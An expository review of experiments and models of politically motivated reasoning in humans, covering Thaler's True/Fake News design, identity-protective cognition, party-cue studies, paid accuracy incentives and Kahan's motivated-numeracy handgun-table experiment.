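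Suppose a Republican answers 60. He then gets a message saying that the true answer is greater than 60. The message comes from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. He has to say how likely it is that True News sent it.

True News would send this message only if the answer is above 60, and he has just said that the chance of that is one half. Fake News would send it only if the answer is below 60, which also has a chance of one half. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the message should not affect his trust. The same reasoning applies if the message is that the answer is below 60. It also applies to a Democrat who answers 45, however much their prior beliefs about crime differ, because the experiment bases each message on the participant's own guess.

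Thaler's model of a motivated reasoner adds one term to Bayes' rule. In terms of odds, it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × e^(φ(m_T − m_F))

The odds in the formula are the odds that the message came from True News. m_T is how attractive the participant finds what the message would imply about the answer if it came from True News, and m_F is the same measure if it came from Fake News. φ is his susceptibility, or how much attractiveness affects his judgement. If φ is 0, the extra term equals 1 and the formula is ordinary Bayes' rule. If φ is positive, he treats his wish as if it were another piece of evidence. Because the likelihood ratio is 1 for both messages, only the extra term can make him trust one more than the other. Giving too much or too little weight to prior beliefs or evidence could not create this difference, because it would affect both messages equally.

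The main analysis covered 897 Americans who preferred one of the two main parties and took part online in 2018. Accurate answers improved their chance of a $10 bonus. On average, they thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6 points). The difference was clear on eight of the nine political topics, which included climate change, refugees and racial discrimination. It was about 4 points for people who rated the two parties almost equally and about 14 for those who rated them at opposite ends of the scale. Participants trusted messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, less than messages that suited their party but more than those that didn't. A preregistered replication on a new sample a year later gave the same results.

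Half of the participants could also revise their original guess. They followed congenial messages more often than uncongenial ones, and they moved away from the average guess more often than towards it. The messages widened disagreement even though they gave participants no valid reason to change their guesses.

Participants also trusted false messages about political topics 6 points more than true ones. Thaler suggests that many of their wrong guesses came from earlier motivated reasoning. A person who wants the murder rate to be high will tend to guess too high, and he will then get a Fake News message that it is higher still.

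The bias is small when expressed as a likelihood ratio. Average trust was roughly 62 per cent for congenial messages and 53 per cent for uncongenial ones, about what we would expect if people treated their wish as evidence with a ratio of 1.2. A study with a ratio of 3 would easily outweigh that. But if the same bias affected every piece of evidence a person met, its combined effect over six pieces would be enough to cancel out such a study.

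### How secure the result is

Some participants may have answered to support their party instead of stating their beliefs. Thaler argues that they would have done this in their first guess too, and so would have had no reason to shift further towards their party afterwards. Participants might also have taken "Fake News" to mean a source biased against their side. In that case they should have revised their guesses more after a congenial message than after an uncongenial one they trusted equally, but there was no clear sign that they did.

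People's first guesses may also not have quite matched their beliefs, which is harder to exclude. Suppose a Republican guesses that the murder rate is 60 but would guess slightly higher after thinking a little longer. He then has a good reason to trust the message that it is greater than 60. Thaler found that people spent about as long on congenial messages as on uncongenial ones, 14.6 and 14.8 seconds on average, and took this as evidence against the explanation. This doesn't fully rule it out, because the same amount of extra thought about both kinds of message would produce the effect.

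Even a small mismatch between people's guesses and their actual beliefs could make them trust congenial messages more. If they thought there was a 54.5 per cent chance that the answer lay on their party's side of their guess, and had no other reason to trust or distrust the source, they should trust congenial messages 9 points more than uncongenial ones. But their guesses would have to err against their own party on nearly every topic, even though they could earn more by stating their median accurately. Participants might have stayed too close to a figure given in the question, such as the 54 murders per million, but not every question supplied one. Motivated reasoning is the simpler explanation, though the experiment depends heavily on the accuracy of those first guesses.

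Thaler also had to assume that people's party preference showed what they wanted to be true. The experiment cannot distinguish strong wishes from a strong tendency to let wishes affect beliefs, because both increase the same term in the model. People also rarely receive political information in the form used in the experiment, as a statement that a figure such as the murder rate is higher than their own estimate.

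### Rating a study before knowing its result

Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, used more realistic material. In four experiments with 4,010 participants, some people rated the quality of a politically relevant study before learning its result, and others rated the same study afterwards. People in the first group could not favour the study for supporting their side, so their ratings serve as an impartial benchmark. Supporters of a policy who rate a favourable study above the benchmark are being generous to it, and opponents who rate it below are being harsh. Comparing supporters only with opponents would not show which group's ratings had shifted.

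The experiments also measured people's wishes separately from their beliefs. In the dissertation behind the work, Celniker measured both how much participants supported a policy and how effective they thought it was. Someone can support a handgun ban because she thinks private citizens should not carry guns, yet doubt that it would reduce crime. In the last experiment, the two measures were participants' feelings about the political sides and their existing beliefs about partisan bias.

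Celniker and Ditto found that preferences and prior beliefs independently biased the ratings of people who knew the result. This is probably the best evidence that preferences affect how people judge the kind of study they might read about in the news. Unlike Thaler's experiment, it does not use artificial messages or depend on people stating an exact median.

This conclusion depends on how well Celniker and Ditto measured prior beliefs. Two people who both call a ban "somewhat effective" may differ in how sure they are, and the one who supports the ban more strongly may well be more certain. If so, some of the apparent influence of preference is really the influence of a belief that the question failed to capture. Celniker and Ditto also measured preferences instead of assigning them, so something else that goes along with support for a policy could have affected the ratings.

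The influence of prior beliefs may be reasonable. As the example of the unreliable source showed, an improbable result can be a good reason to trust its source less. Someone who lowers her rating of a study after learning its result has departed from the blinded benchmark, but she may have learned something about the study from the result. Celniker and Ditto argue that the long dispute over partisan bias stems largely from confusing how people reason with how they ought to reason. Their findings mainly concern how people reason.

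### Changing what people want

Researchers could distinguish desire from prior belief more directly by changing what people want without changing their beliefs. Kunda and Klein did roughly this when they assigned a trivia player as a participant's partner or opponent, but researchers can't randomly assign people a political party. Merola reports wide agreement in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a successful test has to manipulate motives, and argues that no one has yet done so cleanly.

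Druckman and McGrath describe an attempt by Toby Bolsen and colleagues to tell desire apart from prior belief. Participants read about an American energy law. In some versions one of the parties appeared to endorse it, and in others neither did. Some participants were told they would have to justify their party affiliation, some were told they would have to justify their view of the law, and the rest were told neither. Those who expected to justify their view of the law ignored the endorsements. The other two groups backed the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. The difference suggests that goals matter, but people told to justify their party affiliation may also have felt they should answer like loyal members, whatever they thought of the law.

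*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) uses a different method, based on the order in which people receive information. Under Bayes' rule, the order doesn't affect the final belief, because multiplying by two likelihood ratios gives the same result in either order. But a desire can distort how people read an argument only if they already have that desire. Someone who knows that her party supports a proposal may dismiss an argument against it, but she has no partisan reason to do so if she reads the argument before learning her party's position.

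In Little and Nunnari's first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real ballot proposals that each had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show supporters from either party. People's support was about 12 percentage points higher when the endorsement came from their own party rather than the other one. This effect was more than twice as large as that of reading an argument for the proposal rather than one against it. People also rated arguments as better when they agreed with them. Researchers have often treated both the endorsement effect and these higher ratings as signs of motivated reasoning. Yet the endorsement had no more effect when it came first than when it came second, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an advantage of much more than one percentage point.

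In a second study, again with 1,500 participants, the researchers assigned each person to write an argument for or against a proposal, with a possible bonus for the more persuasive of two arguments. Some learned their side before reading about the proposal and others afterwards. Arguing for the proposal instead of against it raised support by about 7 points among those who learned their side afterwards, and by nearly 12 among those who learned it beforehand. Those who knew beforehand also made more use of the material that supported their side.

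Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than many researchers believe, and arises mainly when people are arguing. The first study is good evidence that people do not automatically judge arguments by their party label. But to vary the party endorsements, the study had to use proposals without a strong partisan history, and few people can have cared deeply whether their party was right about those. People already know where the parties stand on abortion or guns, so this method cannot test the issues on which the desire for one's party to be right is likely to be strongest.

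The second study did change people's goals, but it gave them the goal of arguing well, which isn't quite the same as wanting something to be true. A lawyer will look through a file for facts that help her client without caring who deserves to win. She may end up more convinced of her client's case simply because she knows that side better. Little and Nunnari mention a related experiment in which changing people's incentives to pay attention to information had much the same effect as giving them a position to argue. They found only weak evidence that people remembered congenial information better, so attention while reading seems the more likely explanation.

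### Learning which sources to trust

Good evidence that the other party's sources are reliable should change people's minds if they distrust those sources because they expect them to be wrong, but it should have little effect if they distrust them because they want to. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) reports three experiments on this question, in which participants repeatedly received messages from sources in their own party or the other one and then learned which sources had been right.

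At first, participants gave more weight to sources from their own party, especially if they strongly disliked the other party. With experience this bias shrank, and sometimes it reversed, as people on both sides came to rely on whichever sources had proved accurate. They learned just as well from political messages as from neutral ones, and paying them for accuracy made no difference. They learned less well when the sources' reliability was more uncertain.

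These results are difficult to explain if people care more about protecting their side than about being right, but they are compatible with a weaker wish of the kind Thaler measured. In his model, enough evidence outweighs the wish. The initial bias may have come from an honest expectation that their own side's sources would be more accurate, or from a hope that they would be.

Outside the laboratory, people rarely learn within seconds whether a political claim was correct. Years may pass before anyone can judge the effects of a handgun ban, and the two sides will probably still disagree about them. A bias that fades quickly with good feedback could therefore last indefinitely without it. *Bayesian or biased?*, another experiment that compared people's beliefs with those of an unbiased Bayesian, found that more analytic thinkers came closer to that benchmark. This is further evidence against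 the view that people use their intelligence mainly to defend their side.

### Models of motivated belief

Thaler's formula treats a wish as additional evidence. In Rigoli's (2026) *Bayes or Pascal?*, the wish enters later. The mind first uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each claim is, then chooses which to believe by weighing what the person stands to gain or lose from believing each one if it is true and if it is false. The person is aware of the resulting belief but not of either step. The title refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that the possible reward for believing in God is great enough to justify belief even if his existence is unlikely.

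Rigoli gives the example of someone deciding whether climate change is real. Suppose the evidence makes it only 20 per cent likely. Believing in it is worth 10 to her if it is real and 2 if it isn't, in some common unit of value, so the expected value of believing in it is

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

If the expected value of believing that climate change is a hoax is 2, she will believe in climate change, even though she has unconsciously judged it improbable. Her confidence depends on the difference between the two expected values, here 1.6. The head of an oil company, who would lose a great deal by wrongly accepting climate change, might deny it despite much stronger evidence for it.

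Under the model, large enough rewards for accuracy should reduce motivated belief. Suppose that believing in the hoax is worth 2 to the woman whether or not it is true, and that someone offers her a further 10 for being right. The expected value of believing in climate change rises to 5.6, but that of believing in the hoax rises to 10, so her belief should flip. In *Facts Over Partisanship*, payment made no difference, although people who already wanted to be accurate would have had little to gain from it. Thaler's participants showed a bias even with money at stake, but the amount may have been too small to remove it.

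Rigoli aimed to make the idea of motivated reasoning precise, not to show how often it happens. The model is weak as an explanation because it allows for almost any belief. With the values in the example, before the added reward, the woman would believe in climate change at any probability above zero. Unless researchers can measure what a belief is worth to someone without looking at what she believes, they can always choose values that produce the belief they observe, which is the circularity Kahan warned about.

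Little, Schnakenberg and Turner (2022), in *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability*, modelled voters who judge a politician partly by what they would like to believe. These voters disagree because they want different things, and their beliefs respond less to how well the politician performs. Little and colleagues found that this weaker response, which they call desensitization, is generally what makes it harder for voters to hold politicians to account, more than partisan disagreement. But they also proved that their model can be translated into standard ones, in which each motivated voter corresponds to an unmotivated voter who follows Bayes' rule perfectly and differs from others only in preferences or information.

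Suppose a woman has no evidence either way about whether a handgun ban works. Her odds that it works should be 1, but wanting it to work multiplies them by 4, so she puts the probability at 0.8. A man has reached the same 0.8 by reading a good deal of sound research. If both then read a study with a likelihood ratio of 3, Bayes' rule raises both probabilities to 0.92, and their answers will stay identical however many more studies they both read. Even Thaler's messages would not distinguish them, because each message is based on the person's own median, whatever produced it.

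Little and Nunnari accept that this form of motivated reasoning is nearly impossible to detect with any study design, and they consider it the less harmful kind. If the woman's wish affects only her starting belief, and she weighs all later evidence as an impartial reader would, enough good evidence against the ban will change her mind.

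## How group identity and party loyalty enter

Models like Thaler's do not explain where people's wishes come from. A shopkeeper who fears armed robbers has an obvious reason to want a handgun ban to work, but most people who argue about gun laws have little personal stake in them. Kahan argues that they do have a stake in getting on with their friends, and that this drives identity-protective cognition.

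### Why a belief would follow the group

The theory begins with factual beliefs that have come to signal membership in a group. A stranger's view on whether handgun bans reduce crime is a fairly good clue to her politics, unlike her view on whether aspirin helps a headache. Once people read a belief as a sign of membership, holding it has consequences that do not depend on whether it is true.

Being wrong about such a question does the individual almost no harm. A man who is wrong about his brakes may crash his car, but if he is wrong about handgun bans, he casts one mistaken vote among millions, and the law will almost certainly be the same whatever he thinks. Disagreeing with his friends can harm him much more, because they may stop inviting him round or take their business elsewhere.

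A voter can have a much stronger incentive to agree with his friends than to be right, as some invented figures show. Suppose his vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding whether the country gets the right gun law, and that the right law is worth $50,000 to him over his lifetime. Believing the wrong thing then costs him half a cent on average. Suppose also that openly disagreeing with his friends carries a one in ten chance of losing friendships and business worth $2,000. That costs him $200 on average, or 40,000 times as much. Even if being wrong cost him a thousand times more, or $5, he would still do better to believe what his friends believe.

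Kahan argues that this way of reasoning is rational for the individual but harmful to the public. If ten million people reason like this and the country adopts the wrong law, each of them has saved $200 and lost $50,000. No single person could have avoided the loss by following the evidence, because doing so would have put their friendships at risk without changing the law. Kahan compares the situation to a tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by grazing one more animal and together they ruin the pasture.

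Kahan doesn't suppose that anyone does this sum. The process is unconscious, and it is "rational" only in the sense that it serves the person's interests. But the $200 is the cost of disagreeing openly, so the man could avoid it by keeping quiet or pretending to agree. For his belief itself to change, agreeing sincerely must be easier or more convincing than pretending, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the costs alone.

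In "Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm" (PMRP), Kahan doubts that many people define themselves by an ideology, and treats political and cultural outlooks as a rough guide to the groups they belong to. He explains why identity-protective cognition is easy to mistake for confirmation bias. If a person's group has shaped both their prior belief and the weight they give to new evidence, the two will match, as though the belief had determined the weight. Identity-protective cognition and confirmation bias should be distinguishable on new issues, where people have no real prior beliefs but can still tell which answer suits their side.

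His preferred test is to show everyone the same evidence, change only what it appears to mean for each side, and see whether people change the weight they give it. This rules out differences in the quality of the evidence, but it does not fully answer the objection that Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raised in 2020, because changing the evidence's political meaning can also change what people have reason to expect.

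### Changing only the party label

Kahan includes an experiment by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen among his examples. In the first of four studies in *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen gave 48 strongly liberal and 31 strongly conservative students what looked like a newspaper article about a state welfare proposal, which had a generous and a harsh version. The generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus full medical insurance, food stamps, job training and college tuition. The harsh version paid $250 a month for at most a year and a half, with partial medical insurance and little else. No real programme was as generous as the first or as harsh as the second. Cohen also varied whether the proposal was said to have the support of 95 per cent of House Democrats and 10 per cent of House Republicans, or the reverse.

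The students rated their support from 1 to 7:

| Students | Policy | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Generous | 5.22 | 3.75 |
| Liberal | Harsh | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| Conservative | Generous | 2.38 | 6.13 |
| Conservative | Harsh | 3.00 | 4.86 |

Without party labels, liberal students preferred a generous policy to a harsh one, and conservative students preferred the harsh one. Both groups reversed their preferences when the harsh policy had Democratic support and the generous one had Republican support. In the second study, liberals who saw no party positions rated the generous policy at 4.75 and the harsh one at 3.31. With labels, liberals rated the harsh policy at 5.00 when Democrats supported it and the generous one at 3.20 when Republicans did. In the third study, conservatives reversed their preference even though they saw both policies side by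 side.

In the third study, students who saw party positions said they had read just as closely as the others and remembered about as many details, roughly ten, so they do not seem to have used the labels as an excuse to skim. Cohen proposes that a group's endorsement changes what people take a policy to be. A Republican who would otherwise think of a job training scheme as giving money away may think of it as teaching people skills if he hears that his party supports it. In the fourth study, the labels changed what students assumed about the policy and which values they thought it served, which supports this explanation. The third study gave it less support, because the labels did not make the thoughts students listed about either policy more positive or more negative.

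The results could reflect loyalty to a party or trust in its judgement, but one detail that Cohen did not predict points towards trust. Both liberals and conservatives preferred the generous policy to the harsh one when Republicans were in favour, and the harsh one when Democrats were in favour, though the second difference was less certain. As in Young and de-Wit's model, support carries more information when it goes against a party's usual leanings. If even Republicans want to spend $800 a month on each family, the scheme may have merit. A student who only wanted to match her party would have no reason to care whether a party's support was unusual.

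Students also denied that party positions had influenced them much. In the first study, they rated the influence of the policy's details at 5.71 out of 7, their own philosophy of government at 5.88, and what the typical Democrat or Republican believes at 3.25. Cohen concluded that people are blind to the influence of their group. In the second study, students who had seen labels rated the parties' influence at 3.46, compared with 2.91 among those who had not. A follow-up with 29 students found almost the same rise, from 2.87 to 3.43. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few students, these comparisons could easily have missed some real awareness of the influence.

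Cohen chose students with strong political views and asked them about a proposal they had never heard of, so they had little to go on besides the article and the parties' positions. But Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about the policy, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026). Encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference.

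### One video, two protests

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2012), in *They Saw a Protest*, looked for the same kind of influence on what people say they saw. Participants played jurors in a case where protesters were suing the police for breaking up their demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked the way into a building. All the participants watched the same video. Half believed the protesters opposed abortion and were outside an abortion clinic. The other half believed they were outside a military recruitment centre, protesting against the ban on openly gay people in the American armed forces.

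The researchers had trouble finding footage that could pass for either protest. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see “They Saw a Protest”*, they used scenes from 2009, when a church notorious for its hatred of gay people came to Cambridge, Massachusetts, and drew large counter-demonstrations. They first checked with judges and lawyers that viewers would believe both stories.

Kahan and colleagues grouped participants by their values. One scale ran from favouring hierarchy to favouring equality, and the other from putting the individual first to putting the community first. The percentage of each group who said the protesters had blocked pedestrians depended heavily on the supposed cause:

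| Outlook | Abortion clinic | Recruitment centre |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy and community | 39% | 74% |
| Hierarchy and individual | 62% | 83% |
| Equality and community | 56% | 35% |
| Equality and individual | 76% | 45% |

The participants disagreed about what they had seen, and a jury's verdict could depend on such a disagreement. Prior beliefs may still explain part of the difference. Someone who has read about activists blocking clinic doors has some reason to interpret an ambiguous movement as blocking. And since the researchers grouped people by values, participants may have been reacting to a cause they disliked, without thinking about what their friends would say.

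Later work on protests gives more support to the second possibility. In *Double Standards in Judging Collective Action*, Reimer, Branković and colleagues (2025) asked 2,776 people in three experiments which of 25 controversial forms of protest, such as blocking a road, were acceptable. People's judgements depended on the protesters' cause, with no consistent sign that they were more lenient towards protesters of their own class, race or gender. Progressives accepted more of the same actions in protests for defunding the police than in protests against it. Conservatives rejected the actions about equally in both cases, but were somewhat more lenient towards protesters who wanted to restrict abortion than towards those who did not. These were judgements about what is acceptable, so they do not show what people would have seen in a video. Reimer and colleagues also note that political identity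 and cause are very hard to separate in real protest movements.

Some people can apparently set their outlook aside when reasoning about one question, even if it divides them on another. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, gave legal problems to 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public. Both groups were divided over climate change along the same cultural lines. In one problem, they had to decide whether the defendants had broken a littering law. Among the public, the answer depended on a person's outlook and on whether the defendants had been helping immigrants. The judges showed no comparable effect. Their training may have taught them to ignore such details, or they may have cared more about their standing as judges than about any political group.

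### When the party leader disagrees with the argument

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested whether an argument loses its force when people learn that their party's leader takes the other side, as it should if loyalty controls how people weigh evidence. Their study, *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, involved 4,531 American partisans and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some participants read a message, some learned where Donald Trump or Joe Biden stood, and some got both, with their own party's leader opposing the message.

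Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that arguments were about as persuasive when people also heard their party leader's opposing position as when they didn't. The leaders' positions did influence people, often more than the arguments did, but people weighed the two separately. Suppose that an argument alone raises Republicans' support for a policy by 5 points, and that hearing of Trump's opposition alone lowers it by 8. Getting both should then lower support by 3 points. If people dismissed the argument out of loyalty, support would fall by nearly 8.

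In terms of Bayes' rule, participants treated their leader's position as a second piece of evidence and did not change the likelihood ratio they gave the first. This is a problem for Kahan's theory, in which the group's position determines the ratio. His better defence is that a leader's view of one policy may not make agreement a mark of group membership, since Republicans can disagree with Trump about a tax credit and still be accepted as Republicans. He could also answer that disagreeing with Trump in an online survey had no social consequences because no friends were watching. That defence is weaker because people in the protest study had no friends watching either. If the habit of protecting one's identity is strong enough to affect what those people saw, it should also have affected how participants in the survey judged a short argument.

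Little and Nunnari similarly found that party endorsements had the same effect before and after an argument. Both studies suggest that parties influence opinion mainly by giving people a separate consideration alongside the arguments, at least on issues that do not yet define the two sides.

### Paying for correct answers

People who pretend to agree with their friends in order to keep them might also misstate their beliefs in a survey. A Republican asked whether unemployment rose under a Democratic president may say it did because he wants to say something bad about Democrats. Political scientists call this expressive responding, or cheerleading. It would create a partisan gap in answers without any difference in beliefs, and so without motivated reasoning.

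In 2015, two teams of researchers tried to measure partisan cheerleading by giving people a reason to answer truthfully. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions with politically awkward answers and paid some of them small sums for correct answers. Payment cut the gap between the two parties' answers by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80 per cent. In *You Cannot Be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna found that paying people or simply asking them to be accurate reduced partisan differences in answers about the economy.

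Paying people for answering "don't know" helps show how confident they are. If a correct answer earns a dollar and "don't know" earns 40 cents, someone who thinks her best guess has a 30 per cent chance of being right does better to say she doesn't know. Without payment, she loses nothing by giving whichever answer flatters her party. Many of the apparent disagreements between Democrats and Republicans seem to have come from people like her, with no firm belief either way.

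People sometimes give obviously wrong answers to survey questions to show support for their side. Shortly after Trump's inauguration in 2017, Schaffner and Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at his inauguration and at Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which showed more people. About 15 per cent of Trump's voters chose the 2017 picture, which was plainly emptier, compared with about 2 per cent of Hillary Clinton's voters. It is hard to believe that so many of Trump's voters could not see the difference.

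Payment may not reveal what people believed all along. Money may make them think harder, as Kunda would expect from a stronger accuracy goal. In that case the gap in unpaid answers at least partly reflected real differences in belief, and payment removed some of the bias behind them. Payment could also make people less sincere. Someone who rejects the scientific consensus on climate change can earn a dollar by giving the answer he thinks the researchers will mark as correct. In both cases payment would shrink the gap, just as it would if the unpaid answers were cheerleading, so the size of the gap alone can't settle the dispute.

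Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, found that substantial gaps between the parties' answers remained even when they paid participants for correct ones. Participants who could look up information before answering also tended to choose sources friendly to their own side. People who only wanted to cheer for their party would have no reason to do that with money at stake, though people who sincerely believed friendly sources were more accurate would. Thaler's participants also showed a bias while trying to win a bonus. Unpaid surveys therefore probably exaggerate how far apart the parties' beliefs are, but cheerleading does not explain the whole difference.

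### Partisans as press secretaries

In *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Williams accepts most of what critics say about the standard experiments. He replies that an explanation without motives may fit the results, but a good explanation should also agree with what psychologists know about other groups, account for the details of what partisans believe and make new predictions. He thinks the debate has stalled because defenders of motivated reasoning never said clearly enough how belonging to a group would bias anyone.

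Many political scientists have relied on social identity theory, which holds that people favour their own group because membership is part of their self-image and they want to think well of themselves. Williams objects that this does not explain why partisans so often believe upsetting things, such as that crime is out of control or that the other party is destroying the country.

In Williams's own theory, people treat a political party as an alliance that competes with others for power and status. When they join it, they take on its interests and so gain a motive to argue for it. He argues that they become unpaid advocates for their side without noticing, and that this motive changes what they believe. He points to experiments in which people were randomly assigned to argue for a position they had no stake in, and their beliefs quickly moved towards it.

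If partisans reason like a press secretary, to defend their side, that would explain their alarming beliefs, because a threat is a good reason to vote for the party that promises to deal with it. It would also explain why they give way to strong evidence. A press secretary who denies obvious facts is no use to her employer, so she admits them and looks for a better way to present them. During the Iraq war, Democrats and Republicans came to agree on the number of American casualties but disagreed about whether it was high or low. They also agreed that troops had found no weapons of mass destruction, but gave different reasons why. In a severe recession, both sides admit that the economy is bad and argue about who is to blame.

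Williams's theory and Kahan's predict that people will adopt different kinds of belief. Almost any belief can show loyalty to a group, and a strange one may work better because outsiders won't share it by accident, but an advocate needs beliefs that could persuade someone. Williams treats the wish to show loyalty as a separate motive that may operate alongside advocacy.

Williams's main argument against the alternative is that different sources of information would explain why the parties' supporters disagree, but not why each side's beliefs are so consistently useful to its party. The obvious reply is that partisan newspapers and politicians slant the information and their audiences sincerely trust them. Williams answers that people also favour their own side when nobody has told them what to think, as in the protest study, and that partisan media are so plainly biased that anyone who wanted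 only the truth would be wary of them. The second point is weak, because Ditto and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans each thought the other side much more biased than their own. Readers may therefore not notice the bias of a newspaper that favours their side.

Williams admits that partisans sometimes avoid hearing the other side's views, which is awkward for his theory because a good advocate would want to know what she has to answer. He suggests several explanations and calls for more research. The theory also risks explaining too much, since it is consistent with partisans rejecting evidence when they can and accepting it when they can't. Little and Nunnari's experiments, a useful check on the theory, suggest that advocacy biases people much as Williams says, but that seeing their party's name on a proposal is not enough to turn them into advocates.

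### Party or values

Cohen's students followed their party against their own values, while people judging protests seem to have cared more about the cause than about who was protesting. In the United States, party and values are so closely linked that researchers have trouble comparing their effects. In Germany, which has several large parties, people with similar values often support different ones. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) used two German samples, of 446 and 1,359 people, to develop a measure of bias and then compare the influence of party and values.

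Participants judged whether 20 factual statements were true or false. Half the statements were about climate and energy and half about migration and crime. For ten of them the correct answer suited the left, and for the other ten it suited the right. For example, it is false that Germany's greenhouse gas emissions are still rising every year, and rejecting the statement suits people who think the country is already doing enough. The measure of bias, b′, compares how well a person does on the two sets:

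b′ = z(share correct where the truth suits the right) − z(share correct where the truth suits the left)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Someone who answers seven out of ten correctly in both sets has a b′ of 0. Someone who answers eight correctly where the truth favours the right and five where it favours the left has a b′ of 0.84, which indicates a bias to the right. A negative score indicates a bias to the left. Because each set mixes true and false statements, a person can't get a biased score just by tending to answer "true".

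People who leaned one way on climate tended to lean the same way on migration and crime, with a correlation of .35 between the two scores. The strength of their bias was much less consistent across these topics, with a correlation of .10, and had only weak and inconsistent links with political knowledge and education.

Stolp and colleagues compared party and values as predictors of b′ in 1,005 people from the second sample. They placed each person's party on a scale from far left to far right and asked about five values, including sustainability, tradition and opposition to immigration. Party identification alone explained about 28 per cent of the variation in b′, and adding values raised this to 47 per cent. Values alone explained about 44 per cent, and adding party raised this by only 2 points. The researchers conclude that ideological bias comes mainly from values, with a smaller contribution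 from party.

The comparison favours values in several ways. The researchers measured values with ten questions and party with one, which recorded the party people leaned towards but not how attached they were to it. Two of the value statements, "Climate change worries me" and a similar one about the growing number of foreigners in the country, are close to the subjects of the factual test, and people may worry about climate change because of what they believe about it. The researchers also kept only statements that people on the left and right had answered differently in the first study, so some link between b′ and political outlook was bound to appear.

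b′ also doesn't show how a bias arose. Someone who reads only conservative newspapers will know more of the facts that favour conservatives, even if he judges everything he reads fairly. The average scores are hard to interpret too. In the first sample, people answered correctly about 76 per cent of the time on migration and crime statements where the truth favoured the right, and 52 per cent where it favoured the left. Germans may lean to the right on crime, or the statements where the truth favoured the left may have been harder.

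Kahan could even argue that the result supports him, since he thinks people's outlooks show which groups matter to them better than party labels do. A German who values tradition probably has friends who do too, and her answers may reflect their views as much as her own. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to study people whose values differ from those of their friends.

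## Whether better reasoners are more biased

If people reason partly to stay in line with their friends, better reasoners may be better at staying in line. Surveys give some reason to suspect this. *Bayesian or biased?* reviews research showing that Americans with more education, scientific knowledge or skill with numbers tend to disagree more along party lines about climate change, fracking and whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. Taber and Lodge also found more bias among students who knew a lot about politics. But educated people probably also follow politics more closely, and so know their party's positions better. To find out whether skill itself adds to bias, researchers have to give people a problem that requires that skill.

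### Two predictions

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, compared two explanations of why the public stays divided over questions that science can answer. One, the science comprehension thesis, is that people understand the science poorly. Most people judge evidence by quick impressions, which can easily be wrong and can be influenced by political leanings. If so, people who handle evidence well should be less swayed by their politics, and skilled liberals and conservatives should disagree less than unskilled ones.

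The other explanation is identity-protective cognition. A skilled reasoner has as much to lose as anyone else by disagreeing with her group, but she is better able to reach the answer the group prefers. On this view, skilled liberals and conservatives should disagree more than less skilled ones.

### A table that is easy to misread

Kahan and colleagues needed a problem that most people would get wrong and a skilled person could get right. They told some participants that researchers had compared cities that banned concealed handguns with cities that did not, and had counted how many saw crime rise or fall over the next year. Participants saw only the four counts, without the totals or percentages given here:

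| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell | Total | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a ban | 223 | 75 | 298 | 75% |
| Without a ban | 107 | 21 | 128 | 84% |

They then had to choose whether crime was more likely to fall or to rise in cities with a ban than in cities without one.

The figures favour the ban, since crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with a ban and 84 per cent of those without. But most people take one of two shortcuts with a table like this, and both make the ban seem to make things worse. Some look only at the cities with a ban, where crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Others look only at the cities where crime rose, of which 223 had a ban and 107 did not. These raw counts mislead because more than twice as many cities had a ban as did not.

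Other participants saw the same numbers with the two column headings swapped. The shortcuts then led to the conclusion that the ban worked, when the correct answer was that it made crime more likely to rise. Two further versions used the same numbers for a nonpolitical question, whether a skin cream made patients' rashes better or worse.

### The most numerate were the most divided

In 2013, the polling firm YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults for the experiment, and each of them saw one of the four versions. They also took a nine-question test of numeracy, which means both skill with numbers and a habit of thinking them through, and got an average of 3.7 questions right. Fifty-nine per cent of participants misread the table, more than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

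Numeracy helped with the skin cream. Among the top tenth of scorers, 75 per cent got the answer right, and politics made no real difference. With the handgun ban, only 57 per cent of the top tenth did, and numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer was congenial. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who got seven numeracy questions right with people who got three. The table below shows how many percentage points more likely the higher scorers were to read the handgun figures correctly, with the margin of error:

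| Participants | Correct answer congenial | Correct answer uncongenial |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

As a result, the gap between the two sides was larger among more numerate people. When a liberal and a conservative with low numeracy read the same handgun table, the one whose side it supported was 25 percentage points more likely to read it correctly. Among people with high numeracy, the difference was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that better scientific education would not end such disputes, because people would use what they learned to defend their side.

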